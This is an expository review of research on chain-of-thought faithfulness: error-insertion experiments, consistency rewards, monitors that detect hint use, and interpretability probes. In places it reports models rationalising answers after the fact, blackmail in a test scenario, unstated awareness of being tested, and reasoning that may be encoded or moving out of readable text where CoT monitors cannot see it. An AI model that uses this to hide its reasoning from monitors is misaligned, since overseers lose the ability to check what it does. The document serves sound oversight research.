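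Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model passes all five checks if it describes the tree and a clear lane to the left, gives the tree as its reason to move over, selects a lane change and plans a path into the left lane. If the planned path stays in the blocked lane instead, the model fails the last two checks.

Foutter and colleagues prove that passing the five checks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be faithful. A post-hoc rationalisation can pass them all, as most of GPT-4.1's explanations in DriveMind probably would.

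The proof that the checks are necessary depends on a strict definition, which assumes that each part depends only on the part before it and follows from it correctly. If a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, writes that it sees a pedestrian, and brakes for that reason, it has reported its process faithfully. It still fails the first check, because that check measures whether the model is right about the scene, not whether its explanation is faithful.

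### Training a model to pass the checks

To use the checks in training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled thousands of examples as consistent or inconsistent, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the check. The critic estimates a probability cᵢ that each link is consistent, and the reward is essentially

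R = −(trajectory error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅.

If the critic gives every link a probability of 0.9, the five logarithms add up to −0.5. If one link's probability drops to 0.1, they add up to −2.7, so a single broken link greatly lowers the total.

The researchers compared this with a reward for trajectory accuracy alone and with a reward that also favoured explanations similar to an expert's. They trained the models on American driving and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

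| Measure | Accuracy only | Similar to expert | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and trajectory | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and trajectory | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Overall consistency | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
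| Average trajectory error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Overall consistency was 4 percentage points higher than with the expert-similarity reward and 18 points higher than with accuracy alone, but accuracy was slightly lower. The gain over the expert-similarity reward came from the links to the trajectory. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded these results, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns in Gemini's judgements.

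Rewarding accuracy alone also raised the model's score, which was only 27.7% before any reinforcement learning. So a reward that ignores the explanation can still bring the explanation and the trajectory closer together.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models cope better with rare events. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement is based on these figures, but the difference is only about five scenes against three.

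The Pinocchio-trained model's explanation responded properly to the hazard in 18.2% of scenes, and its trajectory did so in 31.8%. If the two were unrelated, both would respond properly in 5.8% of scenes, or about four. Both did so in five, so these scenes provide almost no evidence that the model's trajectory followed from its explanation.

### Robot arms that follow their written reasoning

The clearest evidence that written reasoning can steer a robot comes from simulated robot arms. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes an experiment with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before it moves the arm. Instructions that named the wrong object made the model fail far more often. When the researchers left the wrong instruction in place but replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written for the correct one, the model recovered 47.8 percentage points of its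 lost success on the LIBERO-Goal tasks.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the same model. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the gripper commands, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%, so the actions depended on the text. But when the researchers altered the text's meaning, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", the actions didn't shift in the corresponding direction.

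The two results are consistent if the arm uses its reasoning mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. Corrupted reasoning did harm mainly in tasks where language alone determines the goal, which the cameras can't show. The cameras can show whether the gripper is holding something, so a false sentence about that is easier to ignore. This would also explain the DriveMind result, since the models could get most of what they needed from the motion data. A driving test in which only the explanation contained the destination would be a good way to check this.

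In *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model controlling a robot arm saved time by choosing each action using its reasoning text from the previous step. It succeeded 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% when it wrote fresh reasoning first. Its high-level plan usually changed by only 8.4% from one step to the next, so most of the old text was still correct.

Duan and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the action differed from the one chosen after the full text. Removing all the reasoning changed the action little. They suggest this is because the arm's model originally acted without reasoning and seems to have kept that ability.

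Reasoning can also help a robot without affecting the action that follows it. *TacitVLA* (2026) separates the value of reasoning as training material, as a memory for later steps and as an input to the current action. If most of the benefit comes from training, a robot could learn from written explanations and then act without writing any.

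## Tests that insert errors into the reasoning

In the driving and robotics experiments, false reasoning changed some models' actions but not others'. Researchers have studied this effect more closely on puzzles and exam questions. They replace one step of a reasoning trace with a wrong one, delete everything after it and let the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did in their 2023 test.

Suppose a model is solving the small grid with the wall between start and goal. It has moved up from (0,0) to (0,1), but the experimenter changes the text to "I am now at (1,1)". Three things can happen:

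1. The model follows the error. It continues "right, down" and answers "up, right, down", which runs into the wall.
2. It openly corrects the error, for example by writing "Wait, one move up leads to (0,1)".
3. It answers "up, right, right, down" without comment.

The third outcome is the clearest sign that the answer did not come from the text as written, because a route worked out from (1,1) would have failed. The model must have got the robot's position from somewhere else. But it may have written correct steps after the false one and used those, in which case the false step was the only one it didn't use. The evidence is strongest when the error persists to the end of the trace and the answer is still right.

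### A false start about some apples

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, produced such cases by writing the first sentences of a model's reasoning about a picture. One question asks where the yellow apples are, with the options top, back, bottom right and middle. The inserted sentences falsely place them at the top. SpaceR, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on spatial questions, then writes that the picture has four boxes, that the yellow apples are in the top one, and that they are therefore at the top. However, it gives the correct answer, "bottom right".

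Nothing in that trace supports the answer, so SpaceR either guessed or used the image directly. It can evidently answer these questions from the image without written reasoning, since it scored 72.2% with reasoning and 72.1% when the researchers suppressed it. SpaceR's original confidence also predicted which answers would stay correct when its reasoning began with an error. In about 95% of pairs made up of one question it still got right and one it now got wrong, it had originally given the correct option a higher probability on the question it still got right. For another model, Vision-R1, the figure was only 64%.

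The group tested five open models and four closed ones on questions about counting and spatial relations. A language model judged whether the conclusion of each trace matched the answer. To check the judge, people read 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial and found that 70.8% matched. That figure covers both ordinary responses and those that began with a false start, so it isn't a rate for inserted errors alone. The open models that kept their accuracy best after a false start also had the most mismatches, even on ordinary prompts.

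The closed models, which included o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and matched their reasoning more often. But the researchers tested them differently because they couldn't write the start of these models' reasoning. Instead, they put the false start in the prompt and told the model to begin with it. The judge then read the reasoning in the reply, which the model may have written after hidden reasoning.

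Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO to see how outcome rewards affect these mismatches. Accuracy rose, but the reasoning matched the answer less and less often, even without false starts. Adding true and false starts to the training data did not stop this decline. Giving credit only when the reasoning also matched the answer kept the two consistent. With both measures combined, however, the model learned to copy whatever start it received, including false ones.

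Foutter and colleagues saw the opposite in driving, where rewarding accuracy alone brought explanations and trajectories closer together. Zhao's results also varied widely between random seeds, so outcome rewards may not have the same effect everywhere.

### Easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that a model depends on its written reasoning when the problem is hard for that model. They used GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, and kept only problems that the model had first solved correctly in several steps. For maths problems, they changed a number or swapped an operation in the reasoning. For the other two sets, they inserted one of five verbal errors: confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one, reversing a conclusion, drawing a false analogy or denying a premise. This produced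 21,238 continuations for their main model, Gemma-2-9B.

Each cell below gives the model's original accuracy, then how often it followed an inserted error to a wrong answer.

| Problems | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5%, 3.9% | 55.3%, 12.4% | 38.5%, 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8%, 22.3% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 52.4%, 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9%, 40.9% | 40.1%, 65.5% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

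The results for Gemma and Llama fit the argument well. The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, rarely followed the errors, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of self-checking. But they inserted the errors into the numbered solution that the model writes after its long reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the model's context, it could have taken the answer from there.

Comparisons within a set of problems are more convincing than those between sets. Across MMLU subjects, Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%. On object-ordering puzzles, the rate rose from 36.1% with three objects to 46.5% with five and 60.0% with seven. The same kind of numerical error misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the long sums in BIG-Bench Hard.

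Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and 0.8% to the type of error. This overstates the role of difficulty, because they measure it by ranking the problem sets, so any other difference between the sets also counts as difficulty. The type of error clearly mattered on the long sums, where Gemma followed only 18.6% of the verbal errors.

The program also scored some responses incorrectly. Two people checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard responses that it had marked as following the error, and found that 14 had the right answer. In a small random sample, they counted 6 wrong answers out of 25 on BIG-Bench Hard and 4 out of 27 on MMLU, too few to show a difference between the two benchmarks. The program could read the numerical answers to the long sums more reliably.

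Silent recovery gives the most information about where an answer came from, but it was the hardest outcome to measure. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share that the judge labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Human readers checked some of the continuations that the judge had labeled as corrections and reclassified most of them as silent, which supports the higher estimates.

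### Why difficulty might matter

On an easy problem, the model can work out the next result from the question in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to read that result from the text. On a hard problem, it can't redo all the earlier steps at once, so it has to read the latest result from the text, and any error there carries through. The same reasoning applies to Dhoot and colleagues' finding that models could rarely hide their use of complex hints.

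The results on long sums support this explanation. Gemma followed errors that changed the number by one 68.1% of the time and errors that doubled it 66.4% of the time. It apparently continued from the value it read, whatever the size of the error.

The need for written intermediate results explains the exam questions less well. Recalling a fact requires few such results, yet Gemma followed 53.7% of errors on MMLU's "global facts". A model may be more likely to follow an error when it is unsure of the fact. On MMLU as a whole, Gemma followed 31.0% of confident assertions of a wrong answer but only 8.5% of denied premises. Difficulty may therefore increase dependence on the text both by making the model less sure of its own answer and by making it need written intermediate results, and only the latter resembles working through a plan.

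Jia and Mu looked for the difference by training probes on Gemma's internal activity around the inserted step. One probe was 79.4% accurate at predicting whether the model would silently recover, about 12 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Its advantage shrank to 6 points when measured against human labels. The probe may also have been detecting hard problems rather than whether the model used the text. Adding a single direction found by a probe to the model's activity did not change the model's behaviour, but a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error.

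In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for errors that models make themselves. A probe could separate correct traces from wrong ones very well, but the models rated their confidence almost as high for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). Four attempts to use the probe's signal to fix the errors failed. In both studies, internal activity predicts the outcome, but nobody has shown that the signal causes it.

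### How far this carries over to planning

Several of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks involve sequential steps. In "navigate", the model reads a list of moves and says whether they lead back to the start. In "tracking shuffled objects", it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The long sums also have to be done in order. Gemma followed 45.1% of the errors in "navigate" and 18.5% in "tracking shuffled objects".

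The navigation figure probably understates how much Gemma used the text. The answer is only yes or no, and if the moves don't lead back to the start, a false position inserted into the reasoning will usually also give "no". Gemma can then follow the error and still answer correctly.

These tasks test whether a model can follow a sequence, which Malek and colleagues found much easier than finding one, and don't require it to plan. If the difficulty argument holds, models should depend on their written reasoning more in a hard maze than in these tasks, and hardly at all on an open grid where a direct route usually works. Researchers could test this by inserting the same false position into reasoning traces for hard mazes and open grids.

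A driving experiment suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace before it made a navigation decision, but left the images unchanged. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken decisions, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Yet they also found that capable models performed better when trained to decide first and explain afterwards. A model may therefore follow written reasoning it doesn't need, because its training always put the reasoning before the decision.

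The incorrect traces may also have included a wrong decision that the model could copy. Even so, the result differs sharply from that for the DriveMind models, which planned equally well after Song and colleagues swapped in a decision from another scene.

### Removing steps instead of corrupting them

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, then asked each model to answer the question given the remaining sentences. Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. The scores differ widely between models.

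| Model | Film-review sentiment | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Grok-4 (reasoning) | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, and that most other models write steps that their answers don't depend on. But the high scores are hard to believe. Judging whether a review is positive or negative is easy, and the review was still in the prompt, yet when o4-mini received the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between two options would match about half the time, so most of these replies almost certainly contained no answer that the program could read. When a sentence was removed instead,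 an unreadable reply would also count as a changed answer.

The researchers had already found one error of this kind in the program that read answers to a news-sorting task. When they fixed it, Claude's necessity score dropped from 73% to 3.5%.

Low scores are more believable but less informative, because a model that sees the question again can solve it again. Basu and Chakraborty reply that this explanation of GPT-5.4's 0.1% score would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which they consider absurd. But two would be enough, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact, and the model can derive the second from the question.

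The scores also only partly fit the difficulty argument. As expected, GPT-5.4 depended on its reasoning steps more in maths than in judging reviews, but Claude and Kimi depended on theirs more in judging reviews.

### Whether ignoring an inserted error is good judgement

An inserted error is text that the model would probably not have written. A model that ignores the error may still depend on the true steps, just as a person who found "3 + 4 = 6" in their own notes would correct it and use the rest.

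Macar and colleagues found that unnatural edits also have less influence than text the model generates itself. In their blackmail scenario, the models often ignored handwritten edits or soon wrote over them, while some model-generated replacements eliminated blackmail.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K. In 55–78% of cases, the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. In the models' unedited traces, this happened less than 2% of the time.

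Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most unedited traces contain no error to recover from. Of the traces that reached a wrong conclusion, the three models recovered from about 7–11%. The gap is still very large and supports the objection. But models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, where they have no correct answer to fall back on, so difficulty could explain some of the gap.

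Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the inserted error and silently correct it. The models still recovered on newly written problems, which rules out memorised answers, and when the researchers hid the question. These tests don't rule out that the model solved the problem afresh after its thinking ended, since the trace may repeat the numbers it needs. Unlike Yuan's group, Phan and colleagues could also influence the behaviour. They made the models better at spotting mistakes by adding a direction extracted from the models' activity.

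Jia and Mu accept that their errors are unnatural, but reply that models increasingly receive false steps from search results, software tools or other models. That is a good reason to study whether such text can mislead a model, but it doesn't show how the model uses its own reasoning. Their off-by-one errors are a better reply, because they look much more like real slips than doubled numbers do, and Gemma followed both kinds of error equally often on the long sums.

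The objection also matters more when a model silently recovers from an inserted error than when it follows one. If the model follows the error, its answer depended on the text, however odd the text was. Recovering without mentioning the error shows that the model could reach the answer another way in that case, but it may not do so when its written reasoning is sound.

Errors that models make on their own avoid this problem, and the maze solvers made thousands of them. Only 3% and 10% of the solvers' invalid search logs came with correct routes. Phan's models recovered from their own mistakes at a similar rate, and from inserted mistakes far more often.

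## What a right plan with a wrong rationale shows

When a model gives a correct plan after a false rationale, it may have made the plan some other way and written the reasoning afterwards. There are at least four other explanations, and in some of them the plan did come from the written steps.

### Five explanations of a mismatch

Suppose a model is given the small grid with a wall between the start and the goal. It gives the valid route "up, right, right, down", but its reasoning contains an error.

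The error in the rationale may not have mattered. If the model writes that the grid has three rows when it has two, a route along the second row still follows from the rest of its reasoning. To check this, an experimenter could give the written reasoning, error included, to another model that can't see the grid. If that model finds the same route, the error was harmless. The experimenter would also need to change a step that does matter, such as the stated position of the wall, and see whether the original model's route changes.

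A model may also correct an error without mentioning it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues cite an example from Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model wrongly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, when it adds up the three sides. Readers can recognize a silent correction by the correct value in a later step. If changing that value changes the answer, the model was using its written reasoning, except for the false step.

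If the model made the plan without using the written trace, it should give the same route when the experimenter deletes the trace or substitutes one from another grid. Getting the same route isn't conclusive, because a model that loses its trace can solve the problem again from the prompt. It would be better evidence to find the route in the model's internal activity before it starts writing, and to show that changing this activity changes the route it gives.

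The wrong rationale may still have helped the model plan, for reasons unrelated to its meaning, just as logs of unrelated mazes helped the small maze-solving models. In that case, deleting the rationale makes the plans worse, but replacing it with irrelevant text of the same form does not. If the wording encodes information separate from its meaning, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should remove the benefit.

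Finally, the plan may have been right by luck, as many of GPT-4's routes on open grids probably were. If so, the model should succeed about as often as a planner that ignores the obstacles.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart even in a simple task. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong numbers into the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B as it added two three-digit numbers. They read 60 of the continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct sum.

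In the other 10%, the model kept the error but compensated for it. For 252 + 175, it continued from an inserted 500 by writing "252 + 500 - 325", which equals the correct sum, 427. The researchers classify this as justifying an answer that the model already had. But the model could have repaired the calculation without knowing the sum, because it needed to know only that 500 is 325 more than 175.

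### How much an error should change an estimate

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a reader could learn from a single rationale. Suppose the reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a correct plan came from the written steps. Suppose also that serious errors, meaning those that would normally spoil a plan based on them, appear in the rationales for 5% of correct plans that came from the steps and 40% of correct plans that did not.

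If the reader sees a serious error, the chance that the plan came from the steps becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.11.

If the reader checks the rationale and finds no serious error, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61.

So an error lowers the estimate from 50% to 11%, because errors are eight times as common when the plan came from elsewhere. A clean rationale raises it only to 61%, because, on these numbers, 60% of the plans that came from elsewhere also have one.

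The asymmetry depends entirely on the invented error rates, as the table shows.

| Errors if the plan came from the steps | Errors if it did not | Estimate after an error | Estimate after no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 11% | 61% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| 30% | 40% | 43% | 54% |

If a model's rationalisations were nearly always wrong, as in the second row, a rationale without errors would be good evidence that the plan came from the steps. In the third row, errors are common even when the plan came from the steps, perhaps because the reader counts harmless slips as serious. An error in that case is very weak evidence that the plan didn't come from the steps.

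Several plans are much better evidence than one. Suppose a model always works in the same way and its errors are independent. With the original numbers, one serious error in the rationales for ten correct plans gives an 89% chance that the plans came from the steps. With four errors, the chance is less than 1%. Real models may use their reasoning on some problems and not on others, so these figures would overstate the certainty, but the rate of mismatches is still better evidence than any single example.

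### Whether to call traces thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group ran the maze experiments, argue in *Position* that people should stop calling these texts "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". Their best argument is that training with outcome rewards doesn't require the steps to be true or the answer to follow from them. The model has also learned from enough human writing to imitate the style of someone working through a problem, whatever it is computing.

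DeepSeek's R1 wrote "aha" in the middle of its reasoning. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but R1's next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as proof of an insight, but it doesn't rule one out. The computation that produced "aha" may have found a better approach, and the word may then influence what the model writes next.

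The group also describes a study in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to trust it if they saw a trace or a summary of the trace, whether or not the answer was correct. In other experiments, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them the least interpretable.

*Position* therefore recommends checking the solution and ignoring how convincing the trace looks. That is good advice for a route through a maze, but a checker tests a plan only against the rules it is given. It would accept a delivery robot's valid route even if the robot chose it because of a false belief about where people were standing, and that belief might cause an accident on the next trip.

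The maze evidence also supports the group's position less than the group suggests, since valid logs led to correct routes far more often than invalid ones did. The group claims only that any readable meaning in a trace may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it. It makes an exception for instructions that a model sends to other software, because the receiving program must be able to process them.

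### One written account of many computations

Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication but deny that it is enough to explain a model's answer. They argue mainly that a transformer does many computations in parallel, while a written explanation presents one sequence of steps. They cite Anthropic's research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other features that worked out the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one.

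A model may also have several internal routes to the same answer. For example, it could remember that the square root of 144 is 12 and also be able to calculate it. If an experimenter blocks one route, the other may take over. A written rationale that described only one of them would be incomplete.

This matters because many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought did so, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. They describe a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. If the car's model then writes "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place.

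An incomplete rationale can still identify the steps that mattered. For example, Claude may misdescribe how it adds 36 and 59 but still write down 95 and use that number in its next step. A reader of a long plan often needs to know which intermediate results the model used, and less often how it computed each one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can be useful without exactly matching the internal computation.

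Their definition of faithfulness also requires the reasoning to be correct, so any rationale with a serious error counts as unfaithful, even if the model acted on the error. Calling a wrong rationale unfaithful in this sense is therefore not evidence about where the plan came from.

Barez and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation can be valuable even if it is a rationalisation. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor could still use the justification to check the diagnosis. Similarly, a post-hoc reason for a route may help someone check whether the route is safe. They reply that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide biases in how the model really decides.

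### What tests of unfaithfulness measure

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that a model's reasoning can fail the standard tests and still be an accurate report. Lanham and colleagues edited a model's reasoning to test whether the answer depended on the text alone. On an easy question, though, the model may work out the answer in one forward pass, then write a true account of what it did. Editing that account won't change the answer, because the earlier computation determines both.

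The post compares these experiments to a machine that takes over a person's voice. An experimenter asks which language is most common in Paris, and the machine makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The person then regains control for the final word. If they answer "French", they are being honest, but the test would count the answer as unfaithful.

The analogy is a fair criticism of experiments that insert errors, but it doesn't explain why models in the hint experiments wrote false arguments for wrong answers. The post originally misdescribed the hint experiments by Turpin and colleagues. nostalgebraist later corrected it but maintained that the overall conclusion stood.

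The post also argues that written tokens are a bottleneck, because any calculation with too many successive steps for one forward pass has to go through the text. Anyone can read that text, but the model's internal activity is very hard to interpret.

This is a strong argument about long calculations, but it guarantees only that the tokens contain the necessary information, which could be in a code rather than in the plain meaning of the words. The post also relied on the finding that filler tokens don't help models without special training, but several large models now benefit from filler without it.

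### Traces as working memory

The evaluation organisation METR tested a similar idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The paper suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model needs for some tasks, rather than as an account of its reasoning. The trace should then be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

METR gave Claude and Qwen models maths questions they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The questions had no multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails. The researchers measured how often each model solved a clue without reasoning, to find out which clues required written work.

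The researchers used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to mention the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false explanation, but the calculation shows how the model got the answer. This trace fails the strict standard and passes the relaxed one.

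When clues required written work, METR found only three of 21,272 traces that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. So a trace can contain both an accurate record of the work and a false statement about where the answer came from.

A separate model, which saw the question and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used the clue. It also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of cases with no clue. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

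The experiment also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ignored them. The prompt may have made the models more open about using the clues. METR's results held up against modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

The main objection is that models are getting better at working without a scratchpad. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's argument still applies to problems that are too hard for a model to solve internally, but there will be fewer of these. Jia and Mu's results with inserted errors suggest that a mismatch on an easy puzzle is weak evidence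 of how the same model handles a hard one.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues raise the further difficulty that editing a model's reasoning may change how the model uses it. In their main test, they altered a number in one step and checked whether the next result changed to match, which it did 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model just had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered figure only about half the time.

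The model may never have relied much on those steps, or it may normally rely on them but attend to other text when it detects a mistake. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other sums, then made it use those weights while processing an altered step.

| Attention weights | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
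| Recorded from sums with an altered step | 14.7% |
| Recorded from unaltered sums | 73.3% |

Weights from other altered sums did not make the model follow the altered number, so the effect did not come merely from fixing the weights. The model evidently shifted its attention when the text contained an error. A test that only edits the text could therefore make a step seem unimportant even though the model normally uses it.

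In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the number instead of changing the text. The change had the most effect in the middle layers, from about 5 to 19. They suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency in time for the model to avoid it, but that a change in the middle layers comes too late for that.

Fixing the attention weights is also an intervention, and it may have made the model rely on the altered number more than it normally would, so the 73.3% figure does not measure ordinary behaviour. The results come from simple addition, and the effect was weaker at most other steps.

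A model's own mistakes don't raise this problem, but the same ability to detect an inconsistency could help the model work around them, which would make silent correction a more likely explanation.

### Signs of a plan inside the model

Evidence from inside a model can help show whether it chose a plan before writing the reasons for it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic's interpretability team, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word it later ended the line with. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model chose a different rhyme. When they added a representation of "green", it ended the line with "green".

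This experiment is much better evidence of planning than a written statement, because the researchers found the planned word before Claude wrote it, and changing that word changed the line. But Claude planned only a single word a short distance ahead, not a long route, and it gave no rationale for its choice. The experiment shows that a model can plan without writing the plan down, but it doesn't show how often a written rationale hides such a plan.

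Internal evidence can mislead too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, and even methods that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. For a maze solver, one safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained copy. If the probe predicts the route just as well there, it hasn't found evidence of planning.

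Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a text description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original.

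Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A description could contain false statements or carry information in a code and still allow a good reconstruction. The descriptions therefore raise the same doubts as a model's own rationale.

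In a planning experiment, researchers could translate the model's activity into words just before it begins its trace. If the description gave the eventual route, they could alter the activity and see whether the route changed. A simpler tool might help them find particular values, such as the next cell. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. In their tests, it found intermediate values in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

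In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that turning a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, but that a complete account of its mechanisms had been hard to obtain. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools that turn internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
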